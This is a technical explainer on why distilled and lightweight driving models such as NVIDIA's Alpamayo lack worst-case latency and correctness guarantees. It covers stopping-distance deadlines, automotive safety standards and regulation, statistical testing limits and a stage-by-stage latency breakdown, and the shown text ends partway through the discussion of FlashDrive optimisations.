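# Runtime guarantees for large neural models in safety-critical driving: why distilled and lightweight models still lack latency and correctness bounds

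## Large models in driving software and what a runtime guarantee is

A runtime guarantee is an assurance about what a program will do every time it runs. For software that steers a car, it means that the output arrives before a deadline and satisfies stated safety requirements. Researchers are now building driving software around large neural networks that take in camera images and text and produce text or a planned path. These networks can interpret scenes that older software handles badly, such as construction zones, half-hidden pedestrians or an unusual right of way, but they need a lot of computing and their behaviour is hard to analyse. Developers usually respond by making the networks smaller and faster, which improves the typical case, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

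### The driving loop

Driving software repeats one cycle many times a second. Sensors capture the scene. Perception software finds the lanes, signals and other road users, and prediction software estimates where those road users will go. A planner chooses a path for the next few seconds, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. By the end of the cycle, the car has moved and the scene has changed.

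In *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues trace this division of labour to the driverless cars of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency. Engineers could build and test each module separately, which is largely why industry adopted the design. But errors in early modules pass uncorrected to later ones, and hand-built modules struggle with rare situations. End-to-end networks, which map sensor data straight to a path or to controls, removed the boundaries between modules, but they remain brittle in rare scenes and their inner workings are harder to audit.

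A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a VLM so that it also outputs actions, in driving usually a planned trajectory. How much the timing of either model matters depends on its role in the driving system. A VLA that acts as the planner lies on the path between camera and brakes, so any delay in its output delays the plan. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the term "dual-system" for a design in which a VLM only gives advice and a specialised driving module does the fast, low-level work. Late advice then does less harm, provided the fast module can drive safely without it. In several early systems, a VLM only describes the scene while a conventional controller drives. A VLM can also serve offline as a teacher for smaller networks, in which case it has no driving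 deadline.

### The Alpamayo models

NVIDIA, which makes the processors in many of these systems, publishes an open family of driving VLAs called Alpamayo. It is a useful running example because its documentation is unusually detailed and its models vary widely in size, measured by the number of parameters, the numerical values set in training. NVIDIA's reference page *LLM Info*, last updated in August 2026, lists 10 billion parameters each for Alpamayo 1 Nano and 1.5 Nano and 34 billion for Alpamayo 2 Super. The smallest model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, followed in November with 2 billion, and NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents it as a model for use inside the vehicle.

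The larger models are used to train smaller ones that run in the car. Alpamayo 2 Super needed more than 70 gigabytes of memory in NVIDIA's seven-camera test, while DRIVE AGX Thor, the in-car computer NVIDIA intends for the smaller models, has 64. Two techniques can reduce the memory a model needs. Distillation trains a small student model to reproduce the outputs or internal features of a larger teacher. Quantization stores or computes a network's numbers with fewer bits. *AutoE2E* (2026), which proposes a driving design without language, notes that developers of driving VLAs almost universally use distillation to fit research-scale models within the limits of a vehicle's computer. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027.

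### One frame through the model

The technical report behind the first model, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), gives enough detail to follow a single moment of driving from pixels to path. (NVIDIA later renamed the model Alpamayo 1.)

In most of the report's experiments, the model receives images from two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, along with a record of the car's recent motion. A vision encoder turns each image into tokens, the units of text or image data that the model processes. It divides a 448-by-280-pixel image into a grid of 32 by 20 squares, each 14 pixels wide, then halves the grid in each direction to 16 by 10, or 160 tokens. At 160 tokens each, seven cameras would produce 1,120 tokens for one instant, so the report also tests encoders that compress several views together. One uses 288 tokens per instant, however many cameras the car has.

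The image and motion tokens, along with any text such as a navigation instruction, then enter the language-model part of the network. It generates a reasoning trace, which is text describing the relevant facts of the scene and the planned manoeuvre. One example describes construction barriers and a nudge to the right to avoid them. NVIDIA trained the model on traces with a fixed structure called Chain of Causation. Each training trace contains at most one decision about speed, from a list of seven, and at most one about lateral position, from a list of eight. It can include only causes that were visible by the time of the decision. Earlier datasets had allowed vague advice to "be cautious", or explanations based on events later in the video.

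The action expert runs last and turns the network's internal representation into a trajectory. It starts from random noise and refines it over a few steps, five in the report's tests, into 64 pairs of numbers. Each pair gives an acceleration and a path curvature for one tenth of a second. Simple equations of motion convert the pairs into waypoints. Over each tenth of a second, the speed changes by the acceleration times 0.1 seconds, and the heading changes by the curvature times the distance covered. The waypoints form a 6.4-second path that a conventional controller can follow.

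The equations of motion guarantee that the path cannot jump sideways, but not that it will avoid a pedestrian. Because the starting point is random, two runs on identical images can return different trajectories. NVIDIA's sample code for Alpamayo 2 Super sets the random seed before drawing a trajectory.

### What the added capability is worth

NVIDIA tested whether the reasoning trace improves driving by comparing Alpamayo-R1 with a baseline that was trained on the same clips but produced only trajectories. The open-loop test replays recorded drives and measures minADE, the average distance in metres between the recorded path and the closest of six predicted trajectories. On a set of difficult scenes, the error over six seconds fell from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, which NVIDIA reports as a 12% improvement. On more ordinary scenes, it fell by about 5%, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres.

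The model in this comparison had half a billion parameters, far fewer than any model NVIDIA has released in the family, so a model does not need to be large to benefit from a reasoning trace. An intermediate version, which output short manoeuvre labels but no causal explanation, reached 0.928 metres on the difficult scenes, so about half of the gain came with the labels alone. minADE is a lenient measure because it scores the best of six attempts, and a car can drive only one. In a related experiment, NVIDIA scored only the most likely trajectory, and the average error was 2.12 metres before a final round of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and 1.94 metres after the full version of that training.

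Open-loop tests also miss what happens once the car leaves the recorded path. In a closed-loop test the model's actions change what it receives next. NVIDIA ran 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each in its simulator AlpaSim:

| Measure | Trajectory only | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenarios with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
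| Average distance between such events | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |

The off-road result looks solid, but the close-encounter result, which the report's abstract presents as a 25% reduction, does not. The difference is one percentage point, which is less than one of the 75 scenarios, and the error ranges overlap almost completely. The distance score barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87, in the version that counts only close encounters for which the car was responsible. The other road users in these simulations followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car. The scenarios were also chosen for their difficulty, so half a kilometre between events is a poor guide to performance on ordinary roads.

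Later models in the family score much better, though mostly not because of size. In NVIDIA's own figures, the average open-loop error on difficult scenes fell from 1.22 metres for Alpamayo 1 Nano to 0.916 metres for 1.5 Nano, with the same number of parameters. Increasing the parameters from 10 to 34 billion reduced the error by only another five millimetres, to 0.911 metres. The closed-loop score rose from 1.37 ± 0.10 to 1.50 ± 0.13, again with overlapping ranges. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a smaller model in the car, but these results only describe average performance.

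A sensible reasoning trace is weak evidence that the trajectory produced with it is sensible. NVIDIA used a rule-based check of whether the manoeuvre described in the trace matched the trajectory. Before reinforcement learning, they matched in 62% of cases. When training rewarded only good reasoning, the trace's quality grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the match rate fell to 53%. Adding a reward for consistency raised the match rate to 85%. The check counts unreadable traces as failures, so the true rate of contradiction may be lower.

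### Plausible answers without a picture

VLMs show a different weakness when the images are degraded. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built the DriveBench benchmark to test whether VLMs base their answers about driving on what the cameras show. They put 20,498 questions to 12 models in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of corruption such as fog, water on the lens and lost frames, and black images with no visual information.

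Many scores hardly changed when black images replaced the clean ones. On multiple-choice questions about how a nearby object was moving, GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, answered 59.0% correctly with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. Guessing among the three options would give about 33%, and people scored 93.3% with clean images. On open-ended questions about prediction and planning, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score with no picture.

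Xie and colleagues attribute this to clues in the questions and patterns learned in training. A question gives the camera and the object's position in the image, and a model can often guess from these alone that a car ahead is going straight. In the dataset they drew their questions from, 78.6% of the answers about the test car's future movement were "going straight". They rebalanced the answers, but the tendency to guess remained.

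Some models did use the images. Without them, Qwen2-VL with 72 billion parameters fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, and LLaVA-NeXT fell from 55.0% to 34.5%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, most were not built for driving, and the benchmark tested answers about single frames, not trajectories, so DriveBench does not show that Alpamayo would keep driving after a camera failed.

If a model's answers can look equally good whether or not it can see the road, then good-looking answers cannot establish that the system is working. The models had some ability to detect the problem. When the question mentioned the corruption, several replied that they could not tell, which lowered their accuracy scores, but they rarely said this unprompted. In the published version of the study, Xie and colleagues propose using this ability by having the model call external tools when an image is degraded.

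### The two halves of a guarantee

Yang (2020), in *Sharing GPUs for Real-Time Autonomous-Driving Systems*, a doctoral dissertation on graphics processors in cars, separates the requirement into logical correctness and temporal correctness. With a little notation the combined promise looks like this. Let X be the set of inputs that the guarantee covers, H the set of permitted hardware states, D the deadline and φ the specification, a precise statement of what an output must satisfy. Then for every x in X and every h in H:

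T(x, h) ≤ D, and every output y that the program can return for x satisfies φ(x, y).

T is the time from input to output. The timing and correctness requirements can fail separately, since the software can produce a correct trajectory too late to avoid an obstacle, or deliver one on time that leads into it. The two requirements also pose different difficulties. The deadline D is a single number, but the correctness condition φ has to be written out, and a clause such as "the path stays clear of every pedestrian" refers to facts about the street that the software knows only through its sensors. Jiang and colleagues list both real-time efficiency and formal verification among the open problems for driving VLAs.

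Most everyday uses of "real time" drop the engineering requirement that every deadline be met. Yang notes that computer-vision researchers and chip vendors usually mean "real fast" when they write "real time", whereas a car that must pass certification needs predictable software. Suppose the deadline is 100 milliseconds. A program that usually takes 40 milliseconds but occasionally takes 300 is real fast. One that always takes between 85 and 95 is real time, and it is better for this purpose even though its average is more than twice as long. The *Alpamayo-R1* report uses "real time" to mean fast when it describes a measured 99 milliseconds as real-time performance.

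Real-time engineering also classifies systems by how strict their deadlines are. In a hard real-time system, any missed deadline counts as a failure. A soft real-time system tolerates some misses, though definitions differ on how many. Yang's definition of soft real-time still requires a proven upper limit on response time, so a good average is not enough.

### Three grades of evidence

Evidence for a latency or correctness guarantee can be a measurement, a statistical bound or a proof. These support different claims, and much confusion about driving models comes from mistaking one kind of evidence for another.

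The Alpamayo and DriveBench results are all measurements, which describe only what happened on the runs tested. Measurements can show that a system fails, and they are the right tool for comparing two designs. However, a later run could be slower than the slowest one in a test.

A statistical bound extends a measurement to future runs, but only under certain assumptions. Suppose engineers time 1,000 runs and none misses its deadline. If the runs are independent and future driving resembles the test, they can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3 in 1,000 (in general, 3/n for n runs without a failure). At ten planning cycles a second, that bound would still permit a miss about every half-minute. The assumptions are also hard to meet. Successive camera frames are nearly identical, so a thousand of them contain far fewer than a thousand independent tests, and driving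 in a new city or a snowstorm may not resemble the test.

A proof covers every case, including untested ones, but only within a mathematical description of the software and hardware. Yang's timing proofs, for example, assume rules for how an NVIDIA graphics processor orders its work. NVIDIA does not publish those rules, so Yang and colleagues inferred them from experiments. Yang warns in the dissertation that such findings may miss edge cases and that product updates can make them obsolete. If the real processor departs from the inferred rules, the proof no longer applies to the car, even though the mathematics is still valid.

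## Where the deadline and the allowed failure rate come from

The deadline in a timing guarantee follows from the need to stop before reaching an obstacle. Sensing, computing and applying the brakes must all fit in the time that is not needed for slowing the car to a stop. The allowed failure rate comes from standards and laws rather than a similar formula, and these treat a late output, a broken chip and a wrong answer from a network that is running without faults quite differently.

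### Stopping distance as a time budget

A car travelling at speed v covers v·t metres during a reaction time t. It then needs another v²/(2a) metres to stop if it brakes at a constant rate a. The total is

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

If d is the distance at which the sensors first pick out the obstacle, the time available for the whole reaction is

t = d/v − v/(2a).

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that can brake at 6 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, needs 400/12 = 33.3 metres to stop. If its sensors detect a stationary obstacle at 45 metres, it can travel another 11.7 metres, or 0.58 seconds, before it must start braking. If sensing and actuation take 0.2 seconds, the model has about 0.38 seconds to run.

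Forty-five metres is a plausible sight distance for the example. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rules for automated lane keeping, requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. The original text limited cars using these systems to 60 km/h. At that speed, the formula leaves 1.37 seconds for the whole reaction, more than in the example.

The next table gives the time left for the model at other speeds and sight distances, again with braking at 6 m/s² and 0.2 seconds set aside.

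| Speed | Seen at 30 m | Seen at 45 m | Seen at 60 m | Seen at 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.97 s | 3.47 s | 4.97 s | 6.97 s |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 0.55 s | 1.55 s | 2.55 s | 3.88 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | cannot stop | 0.38 s | 1.13 s | 2.13 s |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | cannot stop | cannot stop | 0.12 s | 0.92 s |

Higher speed shortens the deadline in two ways, because the car reaches the obstacle sooner and needs a longer distance to brake. Near the values in the worked example, driving one metre per second faster shortens the deadline by about 0.2 seconds, while seeing one metre farther extends it by only 0.05 seconds. Grip matters as much as speed. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so even the fastest model could not stop it before an obstacle 45 metres away.

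If an overrun delays braking by δ seconds, the car hits the obstacle at a speed of √(2·a·v·δ). In the example, a delay of 0.1 seconds means an impact at about 18 km/h, and 0.3 seconds means about 31 km/h.

The formula also works in reverse, giving the highest speed from which a car with a known reaction time can stop:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − a·t.

With 45 metres of sight and braking at 6 m/s², a car can safely travel at up to 18 m/s if the total reaction time t is one second, and at up to about 14 m/s if it is two seconds. A slow model can therefore still drive safely if the car moves slowly enough. But t has to be the system's longest possible reaction time, so an engineer who knows only the average cannot calculate a safe speed.

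### Why a late output describes an old scene

A model's output describes the road as it was when the cameras captured the images. At 20 m/s, a car moves two metres during the 99-millisecond latency that NVIDIA measured for Alpamayo-R1. Software can correct for this because the car measures its own motion, but it can only estimate how other road users have moved since the images were taken. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers 0.7 metres in half a second, enough to step from the kerb into the car's path.

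Planned trajectories become outdated in the same way. Alpamayo's waypoints are 0.1 seconds apart, so if the path starts at the moment of capture and arrives 0.5 seconds later, its first five waypoints are already in the past.

The delay also includes the time before the model starts processing an obstacle. If the model finishes one run before starting the next, it won't process an obstacle that comes into view just after a run begins until the following run. The worst-case delay is therefore two full runs, so a budget of 0.38 seconds allows at most 0.19 seconds per run. A model that always takes 0.25 seconds can miss the deadline even though each run fits within the budget, because the total delay can reach 0.5 seconds.

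### Rules about time

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for a car's electronics, covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by system malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the people involved could still prevent harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D has the strictest development requirements. A driverless car has nobody on board to correct a bad steering command, so planner failures at speed tend to be rated closer to D.

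The standard lets engineers split a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent components. One of them can have no integrity level if the other meets level D by itself. This appeals to anyone who wants to put a network with billions of parameters in a car, since nobody has a convincing way to develop such a network to level D. Engineers must still show that the two components are independent, which is difficult.

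ISO 26262 deals with time mainly through the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car has to detect the fault and reach a safe state, or at least an emergency mode, within this interval. If the planner freezes just as the obstacle at 45 metres comes into view, and we treat the last chance to stop as the hazardous event, the interval is 0.58 seconds. A watchdog that raises an alarm after two missed cycles of 0.1 seconds takes 0.2 seconds. If a fallback controller needs 0.1 seconds to decide and sensing and actuation take 0.2, the total is 0.5 seconds and the car stops in time. Waiting for three missed cycles raises the total to 0.6 seconds, which is too long for the car to stop in time.

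A second timing requirement is freedom from interference, which means that a failure in one component must not cause another to violate a safety requirement. In software, this includes preventing a program from using so much of the processor or memory that a more important one runs late.

Graphics processors make this hard to establish. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, compare ways to divide one NVIDIA chip between programs. One method physically separates both computing units and memory, but the small embedded boards they tested do not support it. Another method works on those boards but reserves only computing units, so programs still share memory and communication buses. Martín and colleagues also note that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, proposes running several different networks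 on the same input and taking a vote. This may improve correctness, but running the extra networks on a single chip increases competition for memory.

European law contains an explicit reaction time. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. In the original text, a vehicle must avoid hitting another road user who cuts in, provided that the time to collision at that moment is above a threshold. The values in the regulation's table follow from

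threshold = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the difference in speed, β the maximum braking, ρ the time to initiate emergency braking and τ the time for the brakes to build up to full force. This is the stopping-distance formula divided by speed, with a term for the brakes. For most vehicles, the regulation assumes that β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the threshold comes to 1.64 seconds. Vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers can brake at only 2.4 m/s² in this situation, so theirs is 3.63 seconds.

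A tenth of a second is very little time for a large model. (For other drivers who have the right of way, the same regulation uses a reaction time of 1.5 seconds.) But the clause applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the cut-in, so a system that recognises the manoeuvre early has more time than ρ. Manufacturers can also depart from the listed values if they document their own assumptions and show that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk. The clause therefore sets a requirement for the whole vehicle and does not limit the network's running time.

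The brake term also shows that the 0.2 seconds in the worked example is tight. A brake build-up of 0.3 seconds adds as much stopping distance as a 0.15-second delay, which leaves 0.05 seconds for sensing.

### Rules about wrong answers

A network can miss a pedestrian even when the hardware works and the code runs as written. ISO 26262 offers little help here because nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, on "safety of the intended functionality", covers this gap by addressing hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers look for conditions, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, that trigger these hazards, and try to reduce both known and unknown dangerous scenarios.

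The European Commission makes the same distinction in its definitions. Manufacturers have to address both "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, and "operational safety", which concerns hazards that occur without a system fault. Examples of these hazards include false or missed detections, fog and shadows.

A late output can fall under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, depending on its cause. If another program blocks the memory and stalls the planner, the delay is interference, which ISO 26262 covers. If a complicated scene leads the model to write a longer reasoning trace, the output is late even though everything worked as designed. That looks more like an insufficiency under ISO 21448. A manufacturer that assigns timing only to its functional-safety team could easily miss the second case.

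ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers how to derive safety requirements for an AI component, how to choose and check training data, and how to argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. It does not set an error rate that every driving network must meet. NVIDIA lists ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 under "AI functional safety" among the standards its inspection lab is accredited for.

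UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case, a structured argument that supports each safety claim with evidence. It gives long lists of hazards and topics that the argument must address, but largely leaves developers to choose the methods and pass marks. A safety case could include a claim such as "the planner always responds within 0.19 seconds", but the developer would still have to find evidence for it.

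### The UN regulation in late 2026

The United Nations has now taken up the safety-case approach. On 24 June 2026, its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. The other version belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but does not provide for mutual acceptance of approvals. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists this version as Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

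Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) points to a much later date. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and members have six months from then to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, so late January 2027 is the earliest realistic date for it to take effect. An official of the responsible working party also told AFP to expect January, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* in The Korea Herald.

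The global technical regulation takes longer to become national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, each country has to start its own process for adopting the rules, and may conclude that it cannot.

Both versions require an audited safety management system, a safety case, credible testing, recording of safety-relevant data, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are on the road. Testing includes simulation, test tracks and public roads. The draft does not set a single bright-line performance metric, as the law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

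The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply that level, without presuming that any approach is better than another. This makes sense for rules that have to cover very different technologies. It also means that a manufacturer could support a timing claim with a measurement, a statistical bound or a proof, and much will depend on how rigorously the assessor questions that evidence.

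The clauses closest to timing concern what happens after a failure. A June 2026 proposal to amend the draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers describe whether the system responds with a fallback, redundancy, a different type of system or the removal of a function. The existing EU regulation is more detailed. It requires authorities to check how the system reacts to a simulated fault in any individual unit, and a system that can no longer drive must stop the vehicle. Deceleration should normally not exceed 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 20 m/s takes 50 metres, so the routine safe stop would not save the car in the worked example. The regulation does permit harder braking after a severe failure.

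### What 10⁻⁸ failures per hour counts

Discussions of automotive safety often cite a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. The figure comes from ISO 26262, where it is the usual target for level D hardware. It limits the average rate at which random hardware failures violate a safety goal. Typical causes are a cracked solder joint or a memory cell flipped by a particle strike. Engineers have failure-rate data for such parts and can add up their contributions in a circuit.

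The target does not cover software bugs. Hardware parts fail at random, but a bug produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, so the standard controls bugs through strict development and testing and assigns them no hourly rate. A neural network's mistakes are more like bugs than hardware faults. If a network mistakes a certain kind of trailer for open sky, every car with that network will make the same mistake, and a duplicate computer will only repeat it. How often this causes problems depends on how common such trailers are, which varies by city.

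Applying the limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour to a network anyway would permit a planner that runs ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, one dangerous output in 3.6 trillion. Perception networks misread single frames far more often than that, but most of these errors do no harm because the next frame corrects them. A meaningful target would have to count only errors that last long enough to put someone in danger.

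In a footnote, the European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing a system to market. The figure applies to the vehicle as a whole and is based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers can use other measures if they show an absence of unreasonable risk. The figure counts deaths from any cause within the system's driving, including network errors, but sets no separate allowance for the network.

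### How much driving a test would need

The 3/n rule for the 95% upper bound applies to hours of driving as well as to single runs. It holds because, if the true chance of failure is 3/n, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5%. To support a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, a developer needs about 300 million hours without a failure. At an average of 50 km/h, that is 15 billion kilometres.

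A test fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop would need more than 340 years to collect the required hours. In 2025, private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached a combined 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald. If all of them drove around the clock with identical software, they would collect 70 million hours a year and finish in a little over four years. In practice, they belong to competing companies and receive regular updates. Strictly, each update to the network restarts the count unless the developer can show that the earlier evidence still applies.

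Those 300 million hours must also be free of failures. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474 million hours. A system whose true failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁸ per hour has a 5% chance of passing the original test, and a system with a tenth of that rate would still fail it about a quarter of the time.

The EU's indicative fatality rate is less demanding, at 30 million hours without a death. A large commercial fleet could accumulate those hours, but only after its vehicles are already carrying passengers, which helps explain why the new rules put so much weight on monitoring in service. Simulation can supply hours before then, but the result is only as good as the simulator, and the EU regulation does not accept simulation as a substitute for its required physical tests.

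One solution is to split the allowed failure rate between the driving model and a separate monitor with a fallback. If the model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 10,000, the combined rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour. Supporting the first figure takes about 30,000 hours of driving without a dangerous error, and supporting the second takes about 30,000 dangerous errors that the monitor catches without a miss. Both are feasible. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail in situations where the model fails, and fog can cause both to fail at once.

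## Where the computing time goes in a driving model

In the worked example, the model had at most 0.19 seconds per run when the car was travelling at 20 m/s. Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA also lists as 1.5 Nano, needs about 0.72 seconds on a large workstation graphics card. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured that time in *FlashDrive* and cut it to 0.15 seconds without retraining the model from scratch. Their method treats each stage of the model separately, because the stages are slow for different reasons.

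### Arithmetic and memory

To run a neural network, a processor has to fetch the network's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. The two activities overlap, so the slower one sets the pace. The roofline estimate expresses this for each part of the network:

time = max(operations / throughput, bytes / bandwidth).

Throughput is the number of arithmetic operations the processor can do per second, and bandwidth is the number of bytes it can fetch per second. A part of the model is compute-bound if its arithmetic takes longer than fetching its data, and memory-bound if fetching the data takes longer. Adding up the times for all the parts gives an estimate for the whole model.

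Generating a single token is an extreme case, in which fetching parameters from memory takes far longer than the arithmetic. The language part of Alpamayo 1 has 8.2 billion parameters, according to *Training Cars to Reason*, a news article about its release. At two bytes each, they take up 16.4 gigabytes. For every token, the processor needs nearly all of them, and it does one multiplication and one addition with each. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) lists NVIDIA's RTX 5090 graphics card at 210 trillion operations per second, with a memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second. On that card, the arithmetic for one token would take 0.08 milliseconds (ms) and fetching the parameters would take 9.2 ms, so the arithmetic units would be idle 99% of the time.

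When a model processes many tokens together, it uses each parameter fetched from memory for all of them, so it does more arithmetic per byte fetched. With two-byte parameters, n tokens need roughly n operations per byte. The RTX 5090 can do about 117 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so work on more than about 117 tokens at once is compute-bound. Jetson AGX Thor, NVIDIA's robot computer and a relative of the in-car DRIVE AGX Thor, has somewhat more arithmetic throughput but less than a sixth of the bandwidth, at 273 gigabytes per second, which raises the threshold to about 900 tokens. A stage that is compute-bound on a researcher's workstation can therefore be memory-bound on the vehicle's computer.

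The estimate assumes perfect software and full use of the hardware, so it gives a best case. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-Perf, a calculator built on the same formula, and compares its estimates with a carefully tuned version of the robot model π0. That version took 20.0 ms with one camera and 36.8 ms with three, against estimates of 14.7 and 30.4 ms. The gap is larger for the lunar rover model, whose software is less polished. It took a median of 225 ms on the RTX 5090, about twice its estimate of 108 ms. A roofline estimate can therefore show that a model is too slow for a deadline on a given chip, but cannot guarantee that it will meet the deadline.

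### One call, stage by stage

A call starts on the ordinary processor (CPU), which resizes the images, cuts them into patches and converts text and past motion into tokens. This work involves no neural network, and published timings often omit it. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a profile of the model on DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA desktop computer. Preparing 16 images, four recent frames from each of four cameras, took about 0.25 of the roughly 4 seconds total, so this step alone exceeded the 0.19-second budget.

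Image encoding turns the patches into visual tokens that the language part can use. The encoder handles hundreds of patches at once, so arithmetic usually limits its speed, and its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of images. *LiteVLM* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured this on DRIVE Thor with a 2-billion-parameter VLM. Encoding 12 image tiles took 136.9 ms, and encoding an average of 3.5 took 45.1 ms. More cameras also mean more tokens for every later stage, unless the encoder compresses them. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that, in tests with four cameras, one such encoder reduced the tokens per image from 160 to 8 while trajectory error fell by 2%.

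In prefill, the language part processes all the input tokens together. For each token it stores intermediate results, known as keys and values, so that later stages do not have to recompute them. In Alpamayo 1, this key-value cache comes to about 454 megabytes. Prefill is compute-bound on most graphics cards, but a short input can make it memory-bound on Thor, as VLA-Perf predicts for π0's 800 tokens. The cost grows roughly in line with the input: Huang and colleagues' model took 163 ms for 3,214 tokens and 60 ms for 1,063. (One component, attention, compares tokens with one another and grows with the square of their number, so very long inputs cost more than this pattern suggests.)

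Decode generates the reasoning trace one token at a time. Each token depends on the previous one, so the processor has to fetch the parameters again for each, and memory bandwidth determines the speed. Decode time depends mainly on the number of tokens generated and little on the length of the input. When Huang and colleagues cut the input to a third, the time per generated token fell only from 16.9 to 15.9 ms. On DGX Spark, Alpamayo 1 generated 10.12 tokens per second, and its traces were 11 to 20 tokens long, so decode took about 1.1 to 2 seconds.

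The last stage, action generation, runs the action expert once in full for every denoising step. Each pass processes only a few dozen points of the path, too few to keep the arithmetic units busy, and the stage is memory-bound on all five processors that Jiang, Clemons and colleagues modelled. They estimate that refining the path with 50 denoising steps instead of 10 makes the stage take five times as long, while lengthening the path to five times as many actions adds only 40%.

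An experiment by Jeon and colleagues shows the same division in a real program. By default, Alpamayo 1 generates a separate reasoning trace for each trajectory it proposes. When they requested six trajectories instead of one, image encoding took 5.6 times as long and prefill 5.3 times, close to the six-fold increase in arithmetic. Decode took only 1.3 times as long because each fetch of the parameters served all six traces. Action generation took 3.2 times as long.

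Jeon and colleagues then had all six trajectories share one trace and removed some unnecessary memory copying. These changes cut the time for six trajectories from 13.3 to 4.1 seconds, and sharing the trace raised minADE only from 0.725 to 0.743 metres.

### How FlashDrive reached 151 milliseconds

Li and colleagues timed Alpamayo 1.5 on an RTX PRO 6000, with four cameras and a single trajectory. Decode was the slowest stage but took only 271.7 of 717 ms (38%), so even instant decoding would have left 445 ms. The table gives the stage times in milliseconds for each technique. Each of the middle three rows shows the version with faster launching plus one added technique.

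| Version | Encode | Prefill | Decode | Action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87 | 165 | 272 | 193 | 717 |
| Faster launching | 41 | 188 | 171 | 114 | 513 |
| Cached frames | 12 | 60 | 171 | 114 | 356 |
| Drafted tokens | 41 | 187 | 58 | 115 | 401 |
| Skipped denoising steps | 41 | 188 | 174 | 48 | 450 |
| All of the above | 12 | 59 | 58 | 48 | 176 |
| All, with 4-bit weights | 12 | 47 | 45 | 47 | 151 |

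**Faster launching** does not change the model's mathematics. Each pass through the network runs hundreds of small programs, and the graphics processor often waits for the CPU to start the next one. Li and colleagues recorded the whole sequence so that the graphics processor could replay it without these waits, and merged some of the programs. This cut the time per generated token from 17.7 to 11.2 ms. If the card's memory is as fast as the RTX 5090's, that is not far above the roofline estimate of 9.2 ms, so better software alone could gain little more in this stage.

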